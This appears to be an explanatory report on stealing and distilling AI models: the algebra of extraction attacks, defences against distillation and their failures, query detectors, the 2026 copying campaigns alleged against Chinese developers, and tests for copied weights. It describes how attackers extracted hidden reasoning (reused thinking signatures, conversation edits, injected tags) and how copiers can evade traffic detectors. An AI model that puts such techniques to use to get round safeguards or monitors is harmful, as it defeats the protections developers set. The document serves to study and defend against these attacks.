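The customer chose x and knows p, so each answer gives one linear equation. The unknowns are the d weights and the constant, so d + 1 answers are almost always enough to find them all.

For example, suppose a model has two inputs, and the service returns 0.119 for the inputs (0, 0), 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.269 for (0, 1). The left-hand side of the equation is then about −2, 0 and −1. The first answer gives the customer β = −2, the second gives a weight of 2 for the first input, and the third completes the model by giving a weight of 1 for the second input.

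Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of tests, don't produce equations like these, but the confidence scores helped reveal which path an input had taken. Copying one tree on BigML took 4,013 queries, which would have cost about $20 at BigML's highest basic rate.

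A service can slow copying, but not stop it, by returning decisions without confidence scores. Tramèr and colleagues still produced copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries as they needed with the scores.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied similar algebra to language models. Before it chooses a token, a language model represents the text so far as a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

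scores = W × hidden state

A vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, while the hidden state has only a few thousand numbers (h). The model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get the scores, so every list of scores is a combination of the same h columns of W. If h were 2, any third list would be a combination of two earlier ones, however large the vocabulary. An outsider can collect the scores for more than h prompts, put them in a matrix and calculate its rank, which is the largest number of lists in which none is a combination of the others. The rank equals h, the width of the model, which companies often keep secret. The outsider can also recover W from the same data, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

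Commercial APIs gave the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features to work out the scores of all the other tokens. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

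OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack, and few models now return any token probabilities, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). The attack was also limited to the model's last layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 10,000, that layer has a billion parameters, a thousandth of a trillion-parameter model.

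An API that returns only text reveals far less. Each token of text can carry at most about 17 bits, so an attacker would need nearly a trillion tokens to determine every bit of a two-terabyte file. RAND's experts may have disagreed so widely about this kind of theft because they had different models in mind.

### How distillation works

Someone who distils a model doesn't need its parameters, or even its size. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. The process has four steps:

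1. The student's developer collects prompts, such as maths problems, programming tasks and ordinary requests.
2. Software sends each prompt to the teacher's API and saves the answer.
3. The developer discards answers that are garbled or, if there is a way to check them, wrong.
4. The student trains on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. It predicts each token of the teacher's answer from the prompt and the tokens before it, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's token more likely.

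In mathematical terms, the last step minimises

−Σ log P(teacher's token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where P is the student's probability and the sum covers every token of every saved answer.

Copying a model through its answers can be quick and cheap. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) used 10,000 prompts to train a student with 7 billion parameters on the answers of a teacher with 14 billion. The student then solved 67.8% of a set of competition maths problems, compared with the teacher's 78.4%, and 91.5% of a set of programming problems, compared with 98.8%. Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable, so some of this ability predated the training.

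A student model can learn more from a reasoning trace than from an answer alone because the trace contains more to imitate. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, the student has only a token or two to learn from and can't see how the teacher model reached it. A trace may contain hundreds of tokens, each an example of what to do next at that point in the problem.

Traces also help with reinforcement learning, which usually follows distillation in the training of reasoning models. In this stage, the model attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely, which works only if some attempts succeed. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that distillation increased the number of maths problems that a student could solve at least once in many tries. Reinforcement learning then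 made those successes more reliable. Students that went through both stages were more accurate than those that went through only one.

### What the student inherits

A student model learns what the saved answers teach it, within the limits of its size and training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the attacker collects and how much computing power is available. The brief also warns that the student may gain the teacher's abilities without its safety measures. This is plausible because someone collecting useful answers has little reason to keep the refusals. However, the laboratory tests of defences described here measured ability and style, not whether students would refuse dangerous requests.

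Ability and style don't always transfer together. Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared six copying methods in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026), using a 70-billion-parameter teacher, an 8-billion-parameter student and 1,000 queries per method. A student trained only on the teacher's final answers, with the surrounding text removed, averaged 61.1% on six tests, but its writing scored only 0.07 for similarity to the teacher's, where 1 is a near-perfect match. A student trained on complete answers to a series of follow-up questions scored 0.35 for similarity but averaged only 59.1% on the tests.

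Training on more answers did not reliably improve the student either. With plain imitation, its average test score was 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. The student had already been through a developer's full training, and these figures suggest that imitating the teacher added little that the tests could measure.

### Changing the answers

A developer that must sell its model's answers could try to make them useful to read but bad to train on. Jiang tested nine versions of this idea. Some had another model paraphrase every answer, and others replaced a share of the answers with convincing wrong ones. The rest cut long answers short or removed everything but the result.

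The table shows the strongest version of each. The last column gives the accuracy of the maths answers that an honest customer would receive.

| Defence | Student's maths | Student's programming | Customer's maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72% |
| 30% of answers replaced with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68% |
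| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

The first three defences hurt customers more than they hurt the student, though wrong answers did lower the student's conversation score slightly, from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. The small changes in maths scores may be due to chance, which can move a score on 500 problems by about four percentage points either way. That would explain why the student did worse with moderate paraphrasing than with light, and then best of all with heavy.

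Removing the working is the only defence that seems to have had a large effect, but the figures in the customer's column give reason to doubt that result. Accuracy there fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, whereas it would not have changed if the filter had removed only the working. The filter therefore seems to have deleted or damaged many correct answers too. The student would then have been training on bad material, so its low score is weaker evidence that hiding the working protects a model. Programming scores did not fall, which Jiang suggests is because the code itself shows how to solve the problem.

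Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three more sophisticated defences on a teacher with 72 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher favour tokens that a small stand-in student would learn badly from. DOGe retrains part of the teacher so that its answers make poor training material. Trace rewriting has a model rewrite each answer before the customer sees it.

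The experiments tested each defence against three copying methods. Antidistillation sampling had the largest effect, lowering the accuracy of the student trained through follow-up questions from 63.3% to 59.8%. In the other eight combinations, accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less, and three of the nine students either improved or lost no more accuracy than a rounding error. Each combination used only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

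This is weak support for the defences, but it doesn't prove that they are useless. Liu, Zhao and colleagues don't list the student's accuracy before it trained on the teacher's answers. If the training improved its accuracy only slightly, as their results with 100 and 10,000 queries suggest for another pair of models, even a good defence would have had little improvement to prevent.

### When to call a defence broken

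Most tests assume an attacker who makes little effort, asking each question once and training on whatever answer comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell whether a defence works without specifying the attacker. They want researchers to state how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts they have, and what the API allows, since some APIs let customers write the beginning of the model's reply.

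They showed how much this matters by retesting antidistillation sampling on 5,231 school maths problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. In the original evaluation, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% at a cost of 20% of the teacher's. Libon and colleagues then gave the attacker some modest advantages:

- Deleting repetitive passages from the saved answers recovered much of the lost accuracy and needed no extra queries.
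- Making twice as many queries, and asking again when an answer was wrong, recovered nearly all of it at the three weakest settings of the defence.
- Supplying the first word of each reply added about five more percentage points. With enough queries, the student then did almost as well as an undefended teacher's student at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate.

Libon and colleagues propose setting the attacker's budget by what the defence already costs an honest customer. A customer who needs a correct answer will also ask again after a wrong one. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, the customer needs on average

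1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 queries per problem,

or about 7,500 queries for the 5,231 problems. A copier should get at least as many. By this standard, a defence has failed if someone who spends no more than an honest customer can train nearly as good a student as they could without it. Antidistillation sampling came close to failing completely at its stronger settings, where it forced honest customers to ask again most often.

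This is a sensible minimum, because a developer can't expect a determined rival to give up sooner than a paying customer. But it fits some subjects better than others, because the attacker in these tests knew which answers were wrong. Maths problems often come with solutions and software can test code, but someone trying to copy a model's ability to give good legal advice or write good essays has no such easy check.

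### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning from API customers, who see a summary of it and the complete final answer. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could rebuild useful reasoning from the summary and answer.

The first experiments used open models so that the rebuilt reasoning could be compared with the original. One model summarised the teacher's traces. A small, weak model then expanded each summary and final answer into a full set of steps, and a 3-billion-parameter student trained on the result. At this point it did worse than a student trained on the original traces. After reinforcement learning, the two students performed essentially the same on the two harder maths tests. The rebuilt steps didn't have to match the teacher's, as long as they led the student towards solutions it could then practise.

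Javaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they also obtained the full hidden traces through a flaw that researchers had reported to the companies. Again, students trained on rebuilt and original traces performed similarly after reinforcement learning.

The extra training also largely undid antidistillation sampling. Javaheri and colleagues applied the defence at strengths that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student's disadvantage almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. It persisted at the highest strength, but the teacher was then so inaccurate that it was hardly worth copying. A developer that tested the student only straight after distillation would have thought the defence was working.

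These students had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained only on maths, and the commercial teachers were not their makers' best models. An OpenAI test on other subjects points to the opposite conclusion. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students trained on exact reasoning traces for coding and defensive security tasks did better than students trained on summaries, even after light reinforcement learning.

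Both results may be right. Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries before training on them, whereas OpenAI's student models, as O'Shei describes them, learned from the summaries directly. The amount of reinforcement learning may also have differed. A summary can preserve the few key steps of a maths solution but may leave out the many small decisions in a long programming task. Summaries probably make copying harder, but a developer shouldn't assume that they protect everything a student model could learn from the full reasoning.

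They also depend on the full reasoning staying hidden. According to *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026), a security company disclosed in October 2026 that it had moved hidden reasoning from one OpenAI model to another and read it there. The article reports that OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

### Spotting copiers in the traffic

Developers can also look for customers who seem to be collecting training data, without changing their models' answers. A single question is rarely enough to identify these customers, since a student and someone copying the model may ask for the same proof. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) therefore examined queries in batches of 1,500.

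Their detector converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar questions get similar numbers. It then compares a new batch with past queries that the developer believes are innocent:

difference = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the past queries − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups contain the same mix of questions, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the difference is greater than 95% of those it finds between pairs of innocent batches. It needs no examples of attacks to set this threshold.

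Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detection method on 14 pairings of copiers' queries with normal ones. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of batches of normal queries and caught every batch that came entirely from a copier. It caught 93.7% of batches in which copiers had written a tenth of the queries, and 59% when they had written a twentieth (75 of 1,500).

Even a low false positive rate creates a lot of work on a large service. If customers send 100 million queries a day, or about 67,000 batches, a 0.3% false positive rate produces about 200 false alarms a day. When a flagged batch contains queries from many accounts, staff must also find out which of them is responsible.

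Four months later, Liu, Zhao and colleagues, who include two of the detector's three creators, got a very different result when they had one copier take most of its questions from a collection of real chats. The detector caught none of that copier's 20 batches, and two older detectors caught one each. The new detector and one of the older ones caught all 20 batches from software that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups.

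The October batches contained only 50 queries, which may have made detection harder, but the copiers' choice of questions probably matters more. In June, the detector caught nearly all pure attack traffic even in batches of 100. The June copiers' questions came from sources such as Wikipedia text, reading-comprehension templates and medical question generators, and often differed in subject or style from the normal queries. If a copier asks the same things as ordinary customers, there is no such difference to detect, even in a large batch.

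Disguising queries can make the student model less accurate. In one June test, which used film reviews, copiers who chose more ordinary-looking queries reduced detection from 84% to 70% when copiers made up 5% of the traffic, but their student's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. In the October comparison of copying methods, however, plain imitation using natural questions did about as well as any other method, so a copier may be able to use ordinary-looking queries without losing accuracy.

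The detector also needs a record of past traffic free of copiers' queries. When Liu, Guo and Dong put copiers' queries into 5% of that record, the detector flagged 62.7% of innocent batches. A copier who was already a customer when the developer set up the detector could therefore make it almost useless.

### What honest customers lose

A defence that makes answers worse is worth using only if it is very effective, and none of the defences tested was. Javaheri and colleagues expect customers, who can compare products, to choose a better model over a better-defended one. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and someone copying the model wants those same steps. Replacing some answers with wrong ones is especially hard to justify because customers may act on the wrong answers.

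Summaries do less damage because they leave the final answer intact, but they still hide the model's full reasoning. O'Shei argues that customers pay for this reasoning and need it when they leave a model to work alone, because it is often the first sign that the model is making a mistake. With only a summary, a customer may not notice the mistake until the model has deleted something. Summaries can also benefit customers by stopping a model from revealing passwords it memorised in training.

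Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in restricting answers on particular subjects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines some cybersecurity requests, which has reportedly frustrated one attempt to copy its skills in that field. These refusals inconvenience security professionals but don't affect other customers. Such restrictions make most sense where the copied ability would be dangerous. They don't help a developer protect its model's general ability to write, calculate and program.

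Monitoring traffic doesn't harm honest customers unless the developer closes an account because of a false alarm. The detectors tested to date used only the text of the queries, which a careful copier can make look ordinary. Given the evidence so far, a developer would do better to treat an alarm as a reason to check payment details, timing and links between accounts than as proof of copying. Javaheri and colleagues also want systems that recognise related queries across many accounts while the copying is under way.

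## Copying campaigns reported by AI companies and governments

In the laboratory, a student model usually learns from a few thousand saved answers. In 2026, AI companies and US government agencies accused Chinese developers of collecting millions of answers, and the largest alleged campaign involved 151 million exchanges in three months. The evidence that rivals collected answers in bulk is fairly strong, although the accusers hold nearly all of it. There is much less evidence on how much those answers improved Chinese models.

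### The first accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns soon after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled some of the best US models, in January 2025. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its API into revealing reasoning traces that OpenAI hid from customers.

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of US models, as Taipei Times (2026) reported from Bloomberg. According to passages in The News, people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, using third-party routers to hide where requests came from, and employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. Such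 code is better evidence of intent than a large number of queries.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

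Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, metadata (information about a request other than its text) and the infrastructure they used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their platforms. Anthropic used the metadata to trace activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and found that it also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The links to individuals are the most convincing of these clues, because an IP address may belong to a reseller and a match in timing may be a coincidence.

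The prompts also looked like attempts to make training data. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. They had Claude grade answers against criteria, which produces the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Any one of these requests could come from an ordinary customer, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

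Other US companies made similar complaints. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee that xAI had also accused Chinese companies. In April, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns.

In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, who had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The figures appear in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the US policy organisation SCSP.

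### Two reports in September

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

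Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers need an intermediary. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, which pass requests on to US models. Other requests go through cloud providers, or through aggregators that offer many companies' models over one connection and automatically obscure who sent each request. If a US company blocks one route, the developers' software switches to another. The developers also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among staff.

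Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers. Five of them were also in the advisory, including Z.AI, which Anthropic calls Zhipu. Anthropic added Xiaomi and SenseTime but did not name StepFun. The daily averages below are the September counts divided by the number of days in each period.

| Developer | Earlier count | September count | Period of September count | Daily average |
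|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (June) | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million (February) | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 (February) | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million (February) | None given | | |
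| SenseTime | None | None given | | |

The June and September counts for Alibaba cover some of the same weeks, so adding them would double-count some exchanges. DeepSeek's count was 80 times higher in September than in February. Some of that increase may come from better detection.

Most of these developers wanted Claude's reasoning traces, which Anthropic normally hides. Alibaba's software made Claude write its reasoning inside text tags before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited the way Claude's API continues a conversation. The API gives the customer a reference to the hidden reasoning, called a thinking signature, and uses it to look up the full text when the customer sends the next message. The two companies saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the signature back into text. Another developer tried more than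 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot of forwarding almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showing them the replies as if its Kimi model had written them, and saving at least some of the replies for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some people using coding tools. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about a person in Chengdu without knowing that it would go to a US company.

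If this is true, anyone who compared Kimi with Claude through Moonshot's service at the time may have been comparing Claude with itself. Researchers can avoid this by downloading Kimi's weights and running the model on their own machines.

Some developers obtained Claude's answers without querying it themselves. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic took this limited selection as a sign that the service was meant to collect conversations. Closing an account does not recover transcripts that a reseller has already sold.

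### What the agencies told companies to do

The NSA, CISA and FBI made three recommendations, starting with better detection. They advised companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. These signs don't depend on the wording of the queries, which a careful copier can disguise.

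A copier can respond to per-account usage limits by spreading the work over more accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. That is one every 100 seconds, day and night. A programmer who leaves several AI agents running could produce similar traffic, so a limit low enough to catch all of the copier's accounts would also catch some honest customers.

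The agencies also want companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. In the laboratory, Jiang found that most such changes harmed customers more than they harmed the student model. Changing only suspicious customers' answers would spare most people, but a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why, whereas a banned customer would at least know that something was wrong. Altered answers to the relayed requests could also reach Moonshot's or DeepSeek's customers, who did not know they were using Claude. The agencies also report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such measures.

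The reported cases most strongly support the third recommendation, that AI companies, cloud providers and aggregators share intelligence. According to Anthropic, Zhipu collected cybersecurity answers from another US company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Each US company could therefore see only half of the operation.

### Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99%

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new methods had reduced the data that distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%, though its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) called the evidence early. The figure covers the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, not the final answers they collected. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that they extracted 10 to 100 times fewer of these tokens than before.

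Anthropic concentrated on reasoning because its own tests suggested that students learn more from it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, while a student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, solving 43 fewer problems. Full traces also had an advantage in OpenAI's test on programming tasks. But 71.8% is still a good score, so the student learned a lot from the summaries unless it was already near that level before training.

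许 describes three parts to the defence:

- API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation in Anthropic's newest models. Attackers had used such edits to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Older models also cannot read newer models' traces.
- A two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests into suspicious and harmless ones, blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic put its false positive rate below 0.1%.
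- Accounts that keep trying face lower usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, as long as the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%.

The first measure exempts accounts opened before the cut-off. Anthropic's September report describes resellers using API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and some of those keys probably belong to exempt accounts. The new rule had been in place for only six weeks when Anthropic published its figure, which gave well-funded rivals little time to find a way around it.

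Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the fall will look bigger than it is if distillers have also become better at hiding. Suppose they once took 100 million reasoning tokens a day and Anthropic detected 90 million. They now take 40 million, but Anthropic detects only 4 million. The measured fall is

(90 − 4) ÷ 90 ≈ 96%,

while the true fall is 60%. A drop of 90% or more probably does reflect real progress, since Anthropic closed specific routes that it had watched distillers use. The exact size is uncertain.

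The defenses also burden honest customers. With a false positive rate just below 0.1%, the classifier would wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, and customers would still pay for them. Some developers also had to update their software to work with the new limits on editing. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which came to trillions of tokens. It could have kept that revenue if it had only wanted to look like a victim.

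### Weak points in the accusations

The accusers all have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used its February report to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. The company said that people were wrongly treating Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed, when much of that progress depended on abilities taken from US models. The three agencies belong to a government that is competing with China over AI.

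Accusations against the same companies from several sources are stronger evidence than one accusation, but these sources are not fully independent. Anthropic shares technical evidence with other AI companies and the authorities, so the authorities may partly be repeating what companies told them. No one has published the raw logs, and SCSP treats Anthropic's counts as allegations that no outsider has verified.

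Even accurate counts would be a poor measure of how much a rival model gained. A coding agent may send hundreds of requests to complete one task, so a million exchanges could represent a few thousand tasks. The counts also include other kinds of use. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it already had, and Alibaba's staff had Claude help build their training systems. Resellers mix several customers' traffic, which makes it harder to attribute requests to one company. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic does not explain how it divided them.

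The advisory contains claims that outsiders can check more easily, because the agencies list the US models that each company copied. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Several of the twelve came out after the original R1 and V3:

| Model | Public release |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
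| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (final version) | December 2025 |

Later versions of V3 explain part of this. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for V3.1 and V3.2, and every US model on the list was available before the final V3.2. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until the end of September 2025, so either the agencies' dates or the list must be wrong.

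The mistake affects one of the advisory's main arguments. In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Stan (2026) says the advisory's sharpest claim is that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3. Most of the US models on the list came out too late to have helped train it, although DeepSeek could have used GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

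Moonshot's entry also contains oddities. The agencies' list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away under a licence allowing almost any use. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In its report two days later, Anthropic mentioned only one distillation case involving Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it described was Zhipu's. Anthropic may have left out something it told the agencies. These oddities look like careless drafting rather than invention, but they are a reason not to rely on details in the advisory that outsiders cannot check.

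Large-scale harvesting almost certainly took place. Anthropic's reports contain details of software behaviour, numbers of accounts and changes of tactics that would be hard to mistake for normal business. The exact totals and each company's share are less reliable.

### Replies from China and the charge of hypocrisy

China's foreign ministry responded to the advisory the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, had not read the specific reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also described distillation as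 a common, neutral technique and said some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models.

The ministry's response defends distillation more than it denies particular campaigns. The US accusers agree that distillation is legitimate. They object to the lack of permission and to the fake identities and stolen payment cards, which the ministry did not address. The comparison with US companies is also weaker than it sounds, because many Chinese developers publish their models under licences that permit distillation. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for example, explicitly allows it.

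The accused companies have said less publicly. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo, according to The News. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the accusation in September 2025, when Nature published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. The company told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been exposed to AI-written text on the web. That answer covers only R1 and OpenAI's models, and it predates the campaigns that Anthropic counted in 2026.

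Critics also point out that US companies trained their own models on books, articles and code without asking the people who wrote them. Fortune (2026) noted the irony when Anthropic made its February accusation. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

A defender of the US companies could reply that a language model does not replace a novel, whereas a distilled model competes directly with the one it was copied from. Many illustrators and journalists would say that AI does compete with them. The charge of hypocrisy gives good reason to doubt that the companies are defending a general principle about consent. It is irrelevant to whether the campaigns happened and to the concern that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards.

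### How much of China's progress came from copying?

The three agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is the strongest made publicly. In the White House's more restrained April memo, Kratsios wrote that copying does not reproduce the full capabilities of US models but produces similar models that developers can sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

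The answer depends partly on the stage of training. A developer first trains a base model on a vast quantity of text, then uses much smaller sets of examples to teach it to reason, write code and follow instructions. The five September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. If each one produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be

190 million × 2,000 = 380 billion tokens.

DeepSeek trained the original V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even everything five companies collected together would have supplied less than 3% of the text for that base model. For the later stage, DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples in R1's main round of training on worked answers. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks to DeepSeek, about 15 times that number. Distillation could therefore be central to the later stage while contributing little to the first, which uses most of the chips.

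Experiments have not settled how much the later stage gains. Anthropic says its research found significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, even in subjects that the exchanges hardly covered. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained a small student model that gained almost nothing from extra answers, but they had far less data than the campaigns collected. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that published comparisons of distillation and reinforcement learning conflict, so it is unclear where the value of a stolen reasoning trace comes from.

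The timing of Chinese progress offers some evidence against the agencies' view. SCSP compares the best US and Chinese models on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests. The US lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before or around the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened over the following year, while they say the copying was under way. However, Chinese developers may have been copying earlier without anyone noticing, and they might have fallen further behind in 2025 without copying. SCSP recognises real Chinese engineering gains and says that these cannot be separated from the effects of distillation using test scores.

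Chinese models have been about seven months behind US ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Copying would produce a steady delay, since nobody can collect a model's answers before its release. The same delay would also occur if capable engineers with fewer chips studied each new product and worked out how to build something similar.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models. The coming year may provide a better answer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios predicted the abilities of distilled models might not last as US companies learned to stop the copying. If Anthropic's defences work as well as it says and other US companies match them, developers that depend on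 copying should fall further behind in 2027. If the gap stays about the same, copying probably mattered less than the agencies believe. The result will not be conclusive, because developers can keep using the transcripts they have and switch to whichever US model has the weakest protection, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Fable and turned to Opus 4.6 and another company's model.

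## Tests of whether one model was copied from another

Public accusations of copying in 2026 relied mostly on logs that outsiders could not see. Copying may also leave evidence in the suspect model's weights or answers. But independently built models also resemble each other, because their developers use similar architectures and train on much of the same web text. An investigator therefore has to estimate how likely a resemblance would be without copying.

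### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for this. The test assumes that the two models are independent and calculates a p-value, the probability of finding a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if that assumption is true. This is not the probability that the models are independent. A low p-value is also weaker evidence if the accuser searched many models for a match, because someone who compares a model with 1,000 unrelated ones should expect about ten p-values below 0.01.

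Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their training started from separately chosen random numbers. A model distilled from another model's answers counts as independent under this definition, so they test only for copied weights.

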